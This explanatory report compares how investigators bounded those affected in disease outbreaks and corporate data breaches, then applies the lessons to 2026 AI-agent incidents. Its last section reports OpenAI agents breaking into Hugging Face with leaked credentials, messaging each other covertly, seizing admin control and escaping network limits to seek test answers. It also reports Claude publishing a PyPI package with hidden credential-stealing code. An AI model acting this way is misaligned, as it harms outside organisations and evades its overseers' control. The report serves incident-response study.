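On 15 October 2001, a member of Senator Tom Daschle's staff opened a letter containing white powder. Officials quickly began giving antibiotics to exposed Senate staff but did not offer them to workers at Brentwood, the Washington mail centre that had sorted the letter three days earlier.

GAO's *U.S. Postal Service* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains why health officials thought postal workers were safe from anthrax sent through the mail. They knew of no postal workers who had fallen ill after the earlier letters in Florida and New York. The recovered envelopes had arrived taped shut. Existing research suggested that spores tend to clump and that a person had to inhale thousands of them to develop the most dangerous form of the disease.

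The first of these reasons depended on unrecognised cases. Two New Jersey postal employees had developed skin anthrax in late September, but laboratory tests did not identify it until 18 October. FBI results available on 23 October showed that the belief about envelopes was also wrong, because the paper's pores were larger than some of the spores.

Quick tests of the Brentwood postal building on 18 October found nothing, and the Postmaster General held a press conference there to reassure staff. Other samples taken that day were positive, but the results did not arrive until 22 October. The Postal Service had already closed the mail-processing area on 21 October, after a laboratory confirmed that a worker had inhalational anthrax. The closure came too late for two other men who worked there, who died on 21 and 22 October.

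*Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak among Postal Workers, Washington, D.C., 2001* (Dewan, Fry and colleagues, 2002) reports that all four Brentwood patients first felt ill on 16 October. A wider zone on 15 October would therefore have reached them only a day before their symptoms began, and antibiotics might not have prevented the disease. A warning could still have helped, because doctors first suspected anthrax in the two survivors on 19 and 20 October, and in the two men who died only on the day each died.

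A zone drawn around the letters' known route would also have missed two of the four patients. Postal inspectors used markings on the envelopes to establish that one machine had sorted both senators' letters between 7:05 and 7:30 a.m. on 12 October. About 195 people worked in that area or in the government mail section that the Daschle letter passed through next, but only two of the patients were among them. The other two weren't in the building when the machine sorted the letters. Staff cleaned the machine by blowing compressed air into it, which probably spread spores again, and investigators later found spores throughout the mail-processing area. The sorting records, though accurate about the letters, could not show this spread.

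Tests also could not identify which Brentwood workers were at risk. Nasal swabs from 3,110 employees and visitors were all negative, but health workers took them nine or ten days after the letters passed through, and swabs become less sensitive with time. In the Senate building, where swabbing began on the day the letter was opened, 28 of 625 people tested positive. Because officials could not rule out exposure for anyone at Brentwood, they recommended antibiotics for the whole workforce. Records show that 1,870 of the 2,403 employees collected a 50-day supply after their first ten days of antibiotics.

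Nationally, about 32,000 people started antibiotics, but officials advised only about 10,300 to complete a 60-day course. Giving a short course first let them treat people across a wide zone and narrow it as results came in. *Isolated Case of Bioterrorism-related Inhalational Anthrax, New York City, 2001* reports that after a hospital worker caught inhalational anthrax from an unknown source, the health department recommended that anyone who had spent more than an hour at the hospital in the previous two weeks be assessed for treatment. Those people initially received ten days of antibiotics while investigators checked whether the hospital was the source.

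People in an exposure zone also have to believe that they may have been exposed. At a Connecticut mail centre, the first environmental tests were negative, but later ones found anthrax spores. *Anthrax Postexposure Prophylaxis in Postal Workers, Connecticut, 2001* (Williams, Noviello and colleagues, 2002) reports that of 94 surveyed workers who had obtained antibiotics, 68 started taking them and 21 of those stopped. Some who stopped or never started cited the early negative results.

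GAO's main lesson is that agencies facing an uncertain and possibly fatal risk should choose the course that poses the least risk of harm. That supports giving everyone at the Brentwood mail centre ten days of antibiotics, but it doesn't determine who else should be treated. Spores also rubbed off onto other mail, which may be how a 94-year-old Connecticut woman caught anthrax and died. Mail centres in New Jersey and Washington handled 85 million items after the letters to the senators, yet hospital surveillance covering 10.5 million people in the surrounding areas found no further cases. Treating everyone who received that mail would have exposed millions of people to the drugs' side effects to protect a few at most.

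### Goiânia and Lanzhou: finding the edge by testing

In Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, many people handled highly radioactive caesium chloride from a small capsule. Officials screened more than 112,000 people at a stadium over two months, according to the IAEA, the international nuclear agency. Twenty people went to hospital and four of them died. Bennington-Castro, writing for History, puts the number with significant contamination at 249, or about one in every 450 people screened.

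Such a wide search made sense because a radiation detector can quickly find caesium on a person, however it reached them. Officials therefore didn't have to guess the route correctly first, as officials had to at Brentwood. Because so few of the people screened were real cases, the test also had to give very few false alarms.

In Lanzhou, north-western China, the known exposure zone grew as more people were tested. On 28 November 2019, two students at a veterinary research institute tested positive for *Brucella* antibodies. *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis* reports that by 25 December, screening of 671 samples from staff and students had found 181 positives (27%). Thirteen people from a distant province who had worked at the institute in August also tested positive. Like the reservists in Sverdlovsk, they helped to date the exposure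 because their stay was brief.

Investigators concluded that a nearby vaccine factory had used expired disinfectant in July and August, leaving live bacteria in its waste gas, which drifted downwind to the institute. By 30 November 2020, 10,528 people living nearby had tested positive. People at the institute were the first to notice the leak, but the institute was only a small part of the affected area.

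*What risk do Brucella vaccines pose to humans?* describes an earlier leak at a Spanish vaccine plant that, like the one in Lanzhou, happened through failed ventilation, but it affected only factory workers. A team in Lanzhou that relied on that precedent might have tested only the factory's employees and missed people infected elsewhere.

The Lanzhou numbers also depend heavily on the case definition. Only one of the 181 people who tested positive at the institute had symptoms, so a definition based on illness would have counted only one case. The count of residents may be too high, because brucellosis is common in parts of northern China and some residents may have caught it from livestock. To estimate how many, investigators would need the number of residents tested and the infection rate in a similar area that the gas did not reach.

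### Romaine lettuce: a wide warning that narrowed

On 20 November 2018, US health agencies told the public not to eat any romaine lettuce. They knew of 32 people in 11 states with closely related strains of *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that can cause kidney failure. CDC's *2018 E. coli Outbreak Linked to Romaine Lettuce B* (2018) records that 11 of the 14 patients interviewed had eaten romaine in the week before they fell ill, compared with 47% of healthy people in a survey. If romaine were unrelated to the outbreak, a group of 14 would include at least 11 romaine eaters less than 2% of the time.

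The agencies had good evidence that lettuce was the source, but they had found no common grower, supplier or brand. Shoppers had no reliable way to tell where a lettuce came from. Waiting would also have been risky, because an *E. coli* illness takes two to three weeks on average to reach the national count. Shoppers could easily eat something else in the meantime, though growers whose lettuce was safe lost sales.

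Six days later, the agencies limited the warning to romaine from the central coast of California. By 13 December, they had narrowed it to three counties and found the outbreak strain in a farm reservoir in one of them. The number of known patients rose from 32 to 59 over the same period. Nobody knows how many illnesses the first warning prevented. The latest illness in the 13 December count began on 16 November, four days before the first warning, but later illnesses might not have been reported yet.

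Labels let consumers follow the narrower warning. Food Safety Magazine reports that producers and distributors agreed to mark romaine with its harvest location and date, or as grown indoors. CDC (2018) told people not to eat romaine if they didn't know where it was from, so the warning also covered unlabelled romaine. When another outbreak occurred in November 2019, the agencies could immediately tell consumers to avoid romaine from Salinas, California, according to NACCHO (2019), an association of local health departments.

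### What carries over to a copied model

A developer investigating a theft of model weights can apply much of this to the intrusion itself. If an account that had access for only three days shows the same suspicious activity as older accounts, it can help date the theft, as the reservists helped date the release in Sverdlovsk. Brentwood shows the risk of assuming that an intruder went only where a file is known to have gone, or that an early negative test proves a system is clean.

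The comparison no longer holds once the weights have leaked. Meselson and colleagues calculated that the dose along the centre of the Sverdlovsk plume fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 km from the source. Investigators who know how quickly a dose falls can choose a distance beyond which treatment is no longer worthwhile. There is no such distance for leaked weights, because every copy works as well as the first, and someone on another continent can use it as easily as someone next door.

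A plume also eventually stops causing new cases. The last known Sverdlovsk patient fell ill 43 days after the release, and health officials can reasonably close an outbreak when no new cases appear for long enough. A stolen model can sit unused on a disk for years before its holder runs it or passes it on, so investigators can infer little from a quiet period about how many copies exist. Contagious diseases are a closer comparison because they reproduce as they spread, but infected people often develop symptoms that a doctor can recognise, while a computer that holds stolen weights shows no such signs.

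Laboratory typing of bacteria is the part of these investigations most useful for tracing copies of a model. Investigators could connect a Connecticut woman's infection to the 2001 anthrax letters without knowing how the spores reached her, because the bacteria in her blood matched those in the envelopes. A model fingerprint might similarly connect a suspicious AI service to a stolen checkpoint. That match could be harder to make, because a thief can retrain a model before anyone tests it, while the anthrax bacteria had not changed between the envelopes and the patients.

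## Case reports from data breaches and stolen keys

Breach investigators also work by matching, but they match digital traces instead of bacteria. They start with an indicator, a trace they can tie to the intruder, such as an internet address or a hijacked account, and search every log they have for it. Each hit may reveal another indicator, such as a second account used from the same address. They add it to the list and search again, and they stop when a full pass turns up nothing new.

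This method produces a targeted zone based on the traces the intruder left. The zone becomes too wide if an indicator isn't specific to the intruder, such as an address that thousands of ordinary users share. It becomes too narrow if the logs don't record a link. For example, if the intruder reached one machine from a different address with a different account, repeating the search will never lead the team to that machine. There may therefore still be undiscovered victims when the search stops producing new hits.

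### Okta: a search that missed one report

Okta sells login software to other companies. In autumn 2023, an intruder got into its customer support system. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, by the company's chief security officer, Bradbury (2023), gives a chronological account of the search that followed.

Okta's first warning came from a customer, 1Password, on 29 September. Okta suspected that 1Password had been hit by malware or phishing. A second customer, BeyondTrust, reported suspicious activity on 2 October, and a third on 12 October. For 14 days, Okta's investigators failed to spot the intruder's downloads in their logs. They were looking at log entries for support cases, but the system creates a different type of entry when somebody opens a file from the general file list.

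On 13 October, BeyondTrust sent Okta an internet address that it had linked to the intruder. Okta searched for the address and by 16 October had found an account with activity that its investigators hadn't seen before. The next day, they used that account's log entries to identify files belonging to 134 customers. On 18 October, they noticed that the log was missing the intruder's final hours of access. Running the query again filled the gap and led them to more downloaded files. The intruder had used data from the stolen files to take over login sessions at five customers, and Okta identified the last of the five on 19 October.

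Okta initially described the number of affected customers as "very small", according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2023). On 3 November it put the number at 134, less than 1% of its customers. On 29 November it announced that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all users of its support system (KrebsOnSecurity, 2023).

Okta's investigators had known about the download that contained these names. According to Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident*, the intruder ran a report on 28 September, and investigators generated the same report during their first review to see what it contained. The logged download was larger than their copy, but they didn't notice until they rechecked their work in November. The intruder had run the report without its usual filters. When the investigators removed the filters, they got a much larger file, closer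 in size to the logged one, that listed every user of the system. Customers in two high-security US government environments and users of a separate support system were not on the list.

Okta correctly counted 134 customers whose files the intruder had accessed, but it mistakenly treated them as everyone affected. The three groups also needed different help. The five customers with hijacked sessions had to check their own systems for an intruder, and the 134 needed Okta to cancel any login data in the stolen files. Nearly everyone else needed only a warning about phishing, because the only contact details recorded for 99.6% of the users in the report were a name and an email address.

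### No evidence of access, and evidence of no access

At the end of its investigation, Okta announced that an outside forensic firm, Stroz Friedberg, had found "no evidence of further malicious activity". Companies often use wording like this after a breach. It means that investigators looked and found nothing, which may be because they had little to look at. Evidence that no access occurred is a stronger finding, because it requires records that would probably have shown any access.

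Suppose there is a 10% chance that an intruder entered a particular account, and that complete logs would show an entry nine times out of ten. If investigators search complete logs and find nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If the logs cover only a fifth of the period, it falls to about 8%, and if there are no logs, it stays at 10%. An investigator could truthfully report "no evidence of access" in all three cases, so the reader needs to know which logs the investigator had. Okta gave its customers and partners the full forensic report, which should help them judge this.

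### The Microsoft signing key: known victims, unexplained theft

In May and June 2023, a hacking group read email at 22 organisations using a signing key copied from Microsoft. A signing key is a secret that a company's systems use to sign tokens, the digital passes that show a user has logged in. Like model weights, a signing key can be copied without removing the original, and the copy works from anywhere. The official US inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), links the group to the Chinese government. It found that the key, combined with a flaw in Microsoft's software, could open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, so at the start any account holder in the world might have been affected.

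The US State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. It could do so because it had paid for a premium licence that included a log of access to its mailboxes, and its analysts had written their own alert for unusual entries. The alert had produced false alarms before, but when it went off in mid-June the analysts investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft. Ten days later, Microsoft traced the access to a key it had issued in 2016.

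Microsoft's own systems were no longer signing tokens with the key, so any token that carried its signature had to be a forgery. Microsoft could search its whole email service for that signature with hardly any of the false alarms that usually outnumber real hits in a search for rare cases. It identified 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures* gives the figure from Microsoft's September 2023 reporting as 25 organisations.

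Some victims were still found late. The State Department found six affected accounts by 19 June, then six more. It found a thirteenth only by analysing the US government's copy of a server the attackers had rented. In Britain, Microsoft first reported three affected accounts, then found others. By 14 July it had notified 63 prominent people there that the attackers had targeted or compromised them.

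Unlike the State Department, other victims couldn't check for themselves. The US Commerce Department learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. The department didn't have the premium licence, so Microsoft had never collected the detailed log for its mailboxes, and turning the log on could only capture later activity. Microsoft initially reported that the first access was on 21 June, but audit logs it supplied later showed access on 6 June. The British victims also lacked the detailed logs, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

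Staff at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) imitated the way the attackers collected email and concluded, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, that the attackers could not have avoided creating entries in the premium log. An organisation that had the log for the whole period and found no suspicious entries therefore had evidence that the attackers had not accessed its email by this method. An organisation without the log could not draw that conclusion just because it had found no sign of access.

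Missing logs also make the start date uncertain. Microsoft dated the intrusion to 15 May, but it normally keeps these logs for only 30 days, and the Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier. That date is 32 days before the State Department contacted the company, so it may partly reflect how far back the records went. It has some independent support, since the attackers set up their first known server for the operation that day.

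Microsoft never established how or when the group obtained the key. It listed 46 hypotheses and was still working through them nine months later. In a September 2023 post, it said the group had most probably taken the key during an earlier break-in in 2021, from a file saved when a system crashed. Microsoft soon realised it had not found any such file containing the key, but it did not correct the post until 12 March 2024. If the group took the key in 2021, it had the key for about two years before anyone noticed its use. The Board also considered it unresolved whether the group had taken other keys.

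Because of these gaps, the Board recommends that cloud companies record all access to such keys and keep the records while a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards. It suggests ten years or more for some of the most valuable logs. It also recommends that customers get at least six months of access logs for free.

Whoever stole Microsoft's key had to present every forged token to Microsoft's servers, so each use could leave a record, and Microsoft could stop the forgeries by cancelling the key. A thief can run stolen model weights on private hardware, where the developer has no records and nothing to cancel. Microsoft could therefore identify the victims even though it could not explain how the key was stolen. An AI developer with good storage logs might be able to explain how its weights were taken and still never learn who was affected.

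### SolarWinds: 18,000 downloads and fewer than 100 break-ins

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies and governments use to manage their computer networks. Between March and June 2020, the company unknowingly distributed Orion updates containing malicious code that attackers had added. The US government later attributed the operation to Russian intelligence.

SolarWinds began by notifying about 33,000 Orion customers, according to Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*. On 14 December 2020, the day after the US government issued an emergency warning, the company said that fewer than 18,000 customers had downloaded an altered update, Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters. In January 2021, CISA's *Joint Statement* with other US agencies said that the attackers had gone on to compromise a "much smaller number" of those customers. SolarWinds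 put that number at fewer than 100 on 7 May 2021, according to TechTarget.

SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* explains that the two groups differed partly because some customers had downloaded the update without installing it, while others had installed it on a server with no internet access, so the malicious code couldn't contact the attackers. Of the remaining customers, only a small proportion had servers that communicated with the attackers' server. SolarWinds inferred this from a sample of DNS data, the records of computers looking up internet addresses.

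Contact with the attackers' domain did not prove a break-in either. According to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, the malicious code checked in automatically, and the attackers could then choose which networks to pursue. Investigators had to look for further communication after the check-in. CISA sorted networks into three categories:

- Category 1: the organisation can confirm by forensic examination that the malicious file was never on its network.
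- Category 2: the file was present, but monitoring and analysis show that the attackers did nothing beyond the automatic check-in.
- Category 3: the file was present and there is evidence that the attackers followed up.

CISA also put a network in category 3 if its check-ins had suddenly stopped before 14 December and its defenders could not explain why. This is a sensible precaution, because the attackers might have moved a chosen target to a different server.

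An organisation needed old network records to show that nothing had happened after the check-in. CISA recommended storing such logs for at least 180 days. A customer that already kept 180 days of logs when the warning came on 13 December could look back only to mid-June, after most of the period in which SolarWinds distributed the altered updates. That customer could confirm that it had installed the update but might be unable to rule out that someone had used it.

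SolarWinds complained that journalists had treated 18,000 as the number of customers hacked, when it was a count of downloads and so an upper limit. The company later estimated that the attackers broke into fewer than 100 of those customers, or fewer than 1 in 180. SolarWinds has an interest in a low number, but the US government's later count of about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, reported by SecurityWeek, broadly supports the estimate. Early accounts had put the number of organisations breached at more than 250, according to SecurityWeek.

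The group of 18,000 customers who had downloaded the update was also too narrow in one respect. CISA investigated break-ins that looked like the work of the same attackers at organisations that did not use Orion, or where the attackers had not exploited it. An investigator who limited the case definition to customers who had downloaded the update would have missed them.

### 23andMe: a few accounts that exposed millions of people

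23andMe analyses customers' DNA and lets them find relatives among its other customers. Between 29 April and 20 September 2023, an attacker logged in to customers' accounts with passwords stolen from other websites. Many reports, including White's *ICO fines bankrupt 23andMe £2.3m for massive privacy breach* (2025), give a figure of around 14,000 accounts. Lewis Silkin's *ICO fines 23andMe £2.3 million* (2025) gives 14,601. The best figure is 18,222, from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025), conducted with the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The attacker entered 14,338 of these accounts in two bursts of activity. An investigator who looked only for bursts would have missed the other 3,884, about a fifth of the total.

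The attacker copied most victims' profiles through other customers' accounts and never entered those victims' own accounts. An account with the relatives feature turned on displayed the profiles of either 1,500 or 5,000 other customers, depending on the subscription. These profiles could include a person's name, birth year, location and ethnic origin.

23andMe first told the regulators in October 2023 that the breach affected 1,103,647 people. It raised the figure to 5,621,179 later that month and to 6,984,430 on 4 December, which is about 383 people for each of the 18,222 accounts entered. Investigators had to work out which profiles each account had displayed and then remove the duplicates, because the same person could appear as a relative in several accounts. Multiplying accounts by profiles would have counted those people more than once. At 1,500 profiles each, the accounts would have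 displayed about 27 million profiles, but the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) puts the company's customers at only 14.9 million.

23andMe had several chances to discover the breach earlier. In July, the attacker logged in to one account more than a million times in a day and crashed the website. In August, somebody claimed to have stolen the data of more than 10 million customers, and the company's security team dismissed the claim as a hoax. The attacker entered another 4,364 accounts in September. The company confirmed the breach on 5 October, after an employee saw customers' data for sale on Reddit.

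23andMe excluded accounts that required a second login step or that customers opened through Google from its initial analysis, because it assumed the attacker was highly unlikely to have entered them. About 18.5% of customers used one of these methods. Searching those accounts last would have made sense, but excluding them meant that the analysis could provide no evidence about whether they were safe.

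Even the smallest count in the 23andMe case, the number of people whose raw DNA data the attacker downloaded, is uncertain. In July 2024, the company reported 18 people. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the ICO found weaknesses in its analysis that suggested the true number might be higher. In April 2025, after a new analysis, the company lowered its figure to four. The regulators haven't verified that number, and 23andMe refused to give them its forensic report, citing legal privilege.

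### How the first estimates went wrong

| Incident | Early figure | Later figure | Error in the early figure | Time until the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Fewer than 18,000 customers | Fewer than 100 customers | Too large, if read as a count of break-ins | Nearly five months |
| Okta | 134 customers | Nearly all users of the support system | Too small | 26 days |
| Microsoft key | Six accounts at one government department | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | Too small | About three weeks to a list of affected US accounts |
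| 23andMe | 1.1 million people | 7.0 million people | Too small | About seven weeks |

SolarWinds' early figure was too large because it counted everyone the attackers could have reached through the update. The other early figures counted only the victims investigators had found so far, so they grew as the search went on. Okta could have made this clear on 3 November by saying that the intruder had opened files from 134 customers and that Okta was still checking what was in the reports the intruder had downloaded.

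First estimates are probably wrong less often than these four cases suggest, since a breach attracts more attention when a company revises its figures. The cases also don't show how long a correction typically takes. 23andMe's total reached the Canadian regulator in December 2023, but the company forgot to send the update to the ICO, which didn't receive it until June 2024.

In all four cases, the company began to understand the breach from outside information. Okta received reports from customers, but its search made progress only when BeyondTrust supplied an address to look for. Microsoft had a report from the State Department, and 23andMe had the attacker's own advertisement. SolarWinds heard from FireEye, a security firm that had found the malicious code while investigating a break-in on its own network. An AI developer that suspects a theft could share indicators early with its cloud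 provider and other developers, and ask whether they have seen them too.

Investigators also tended to date the start of an intrusion earlier as they found more records. The earliest known access at the Commerce Department turned out to be 15 days earlier than first thought. SolarWinds at first believed that suspicious activity on its network had begun in September 2019, but later found that the attackers had been there since about January of that year, TechTarget reports. A developer that discovers a suspicious transfer of weights should therefore save logs from many months earlier, because the intruder may have copied an earlier checkpoint that nobody has thought to check.

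## What AI developers found when they searched their own records in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that their records had held evidence of break-ins by their own AI agents for weeks or months before anyone looked. OpenAI was still notifying more organisations ten weeks after it first disclosed an incident. These delays occurred even though an AI developer ought to find it easier to identify everyone affected than Okta or Microsoft did when people broke into their systems. The developer may have every command its agents ran and the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, and Okta and Microsoft had no such records of their intruders.

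### How OpenAI matched its alert to Hugging Face's break-in

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses, and were looking for help with the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company thought it might be a victim and contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

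On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research network. Investigators at first saw no link to Hugging Face. They traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents had been keeping files in an account on another company's platform, which the report calls Organization 1. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face, whose staff had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server.

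The credentials were the weakest of these matches because two intruders can obtain the same password. OpenAI concluded from them only that the companies might be investigating the same incident. The server name was much stronger evidence because it pointed directly to OpenAI. The two teams made the connection a day after OpenAI's alert because they compared their findings. In the Okta breach, 11 days passed between BeyondTrust's first report and the internet address that let the search progress.

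According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's team was already using open-source AI models to reconstruct the break-in when OpenAI got in touch. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that about 17,600 agent actions were recovered. OpenAI's technical report lists 41 worker servers where agents ran code, at least one machine they fully controlled, and four private code repositories they downloaded. A victim's logs can support a list like this but show little about where else an intruder has been, so OpenAI had to search its own records to find out.

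### Signs that OpenAI had already seen

Agents at OpenAI had been communicating without permission since May. They left each other notes on Artifactory, a program from which they could install software packages, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw signs of both the communication and the internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert about agents probing the research network and traced it to the ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after Artifactory crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the route the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

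In June and July, staff limited their searches to one test or one server. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents were communicating. They therefore had less reason to ask which outside systems the agents had reached. If they had searched for outside contact, they might have found that agents had used leaked Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there on 26 May. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in, but finding the repository would have shown that agents were using other people's accounts.

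A wider investigation in early July would probably have prevented the break-in only if it had led OpenAI to postpone the tests, because the agents got back onto the internet through a separate weakness that OpenAI did not know about and so could not have fixed. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs should have led to a faster response. On 5 July, its staff saved Artifactory's old storage before rebuilding the system. The rebuild wiped the agents' messages from Artifactory, but the saved storage gave later investigators a chance to read them.

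### From four accounts to more than 100 organisations

OpenAI reported on 28 July that agents had used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the Hugging Face incident. The agents relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read the contents of the other two. Agents had also entered a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI separately mentioned public tools that agents had used for sharing text and taking screenshots, because the agents had not broken into any account or platform to use them.

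Deciding which organisations count as affected can also be difficult. OpenAI's technical report describes agents taking over an application that belonged to a customer of the cloud computing company Modal and using it as a base for reaching other systems. Modal confirmed that the agents had not compromised its own platform. The customer was clearly affected, but Modal counts as affected only if the term includes companies whose services the agents misused without breaking their security.

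MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI widened its search to older records and had notified dozens of outside parties by 25 September. Some were governments, universities and public agencies, partly because models often go to official sources when given research tasks. News reports named the US Commerce and Education departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission. An investigator who searched only hacking tests such as ExploitGym would have missed cases that arose from research tasks. For example, TechSpot reports that the agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal was researching public spending on medicines.

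The total of more than 100 by 26 September may describe more exactly the same list that was put at "dozens" a day earlier, rather than reflect a large increase.

The growth since July is harder to interpret because OpenAI also changed what it counted. In July, it counted accounts that agents had entered. By September, its notices also covered behaviour that harmed a website without a break-in. One category, "agent spam", includes posting messages on a public wiki that somebody then has to clean up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security problem, and later as a case of models using unacceptable methods to finish hard tasks. The broader definition is better for deciding whom to warn, but the two totals don't show how much of the increase came from finding more break-ins.

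OpenAI often can't tell whether an organisation was affected without asking it. According to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, which relays the BBC, the company gives each organisation the facts and leaves it to decide whether to make them public. Some organisations might conclude that the information was meant to be public, while others might find a weakness they want to fix. At the US Census Bureau, for example, agents used tools intended for software developers to reach data that OpenAI describes as public, and only the bureau knows whether it objects to that.

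The review covers about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records. According to TechSpot, AI systems pick out possible cases for human investigators to check, and the work uses roughly 7,000 specialised chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI expects the work to take months. Three months at that rate would cost about $45 million.

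The number of cases such a search finds depends heavily on its first stage. Before OpenAI reviewed its models' past reasoning and actions for its August report, it adjusted its monitors to catch more of the behaviour seen in the Hugging Face incident. This helps investigators find similar episodes, but monitors adjusted this way may do less well on unfamiliar ones. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the monitors would perform on an incident OpenAI had not already studied.

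OpenAI's August post also reported that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the Hugging Face incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Investigators with limited time could start with runs on impossible or very difficult tasks. They would still need to sample other runs, since an agent can also get into trouble on an ordinary research task.

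### A missed checkpoint, 53 images and misread alerts

OpenAI did not have a complete list of its own running models. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down everything that used the family of research models behind the break-in. On 29 July, they found and shut down another checkpoint from that family, which the technical report describes as low-traffic. Nobody had tried to hide the checkpoint, yet it had stayed available for six days after the family was supposed to be offline. The report does not connect it to any break-in. A developer investigating a theft of weights should expect to miss some copies on its own network, particularly if it searches for them by usage.

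OpenAI's agents sent training and testing material to outside services, including 53 images that people had given to ChatGPT. Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei* reports that the agents uploaded the images to hosting sites, where anyone with the unlisted link could open them. OpenAI has removed most of the material and is working on the rest. According to Gândul, the images came from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, but the company accepted that uploading them to outside sites was not an appropriate use.

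OpenAI had already separated the images from users' accounts and passed them through a privacy filter. Removing the link to an account protects people if someone sees an image they shouldn't, but it also removes the information an investigator would need to warn those people. Unless OpenAI has another record that connects the images to accounts, it can't tell how many people were affected. The 53 images might have come from 53 users or from one, and they might show people who have never used ChatGPT. A developer could keep the connecting records separately under tightly restricted access, but the separation would then be reversible.

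OpenAI stated in its technical report that the Hugging Face incident did not affect customer data. The later discovery of the images doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the statement covered only that incident. But a user who took it to cover everything OpenAI's agents had done would have been falsely reassured.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI then looked for similar cases and found more, some of which its monitoring had rated as less serious than it should have. In some cases, agents had sent requests to outside services, but OpenAI's alert process had treated them as contained because they failed to get the information they were looking for.

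The monitoring was effectively using the wrong case definition for finding affected organisations. Whether an agent found what it wanted matters for measuring its abilities, but an investigator needs to know which organisations it contacted. A later search limited to alerts marked as successful access would have missed these cases.

### Anthropic's count: three organisations, 15 systems or 9,000 targets

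Anthropic started its own review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It examined 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. On the first day, reviewers found transcripts suggesting that Claude had done so, and the company stopped all such tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic contacted the three organisations involved on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything, so a search based on victims' complaints would have missed them.

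To decide which runs to search, the reviewers had to know which ones had internet access. In all three incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, an outside firm that provided the test environments, knew that this was untrue. If the reviewers had chosen runs by their intended settings, they would have left out the runs in which the incidents happened. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established which runs could have gone online, so outsiders can't judge how complete the selection was.

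The search also covered only cybersecurity tests. That seems too narrow for a full count, because OpenAI's agents reached some outside systems while doing ordinary research.

Reviewers found three incidents in two days, which suggests that the incidents were easy to recognise. In all four runs that broke into one company, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the company's system was real, and reviewers could look for such statements in a transcript. Another run stood out because Claude worked so hard to open an account on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Finding these cases quickly does not show how many less obvious ones the reviewers missed.

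Anthropic's figures give very different answers to the question of how many were affected:

| What counts as affected | Number |
|---|---|
| Organisations whose systems Claude entered | 3 |
| Systems that downloaded and ran a package Claude had published | 15 |
| Targets that Claude scanned in a single run | about 9,000 |

The 15 systems come from the run involving PyPI. Claude believed that PyPI was part of the exercise and published a package there containing hidden code. The package stayed online for about an hour. One of the systems that ran it was a security company's scanner, which tests new packages for malware. The hidden code copied credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. This company is one of the three that Anthropic counted.

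Anthropic made clear that the other 14 systems were real but did not say who owned them. As with the SolarWinds customers whose servers contacted the attackers automatically, the code ran, but there is no report that anyone followed up. An investigator could list these systems separately, as ones that ran the code without a known break-in. Anthropic gave PyPI's team indicators from the incident, which may help them trace who downloaded the package.

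The 9,000 scanned targets need less attention. Scanning usually means checking whether a system responds and what it runs, and Claude went on to break into only one company from that list. Few of the owners would gain much from a warning, but the list is worth keeping in case an owner later finds signs of a break-in from the date of the scan.

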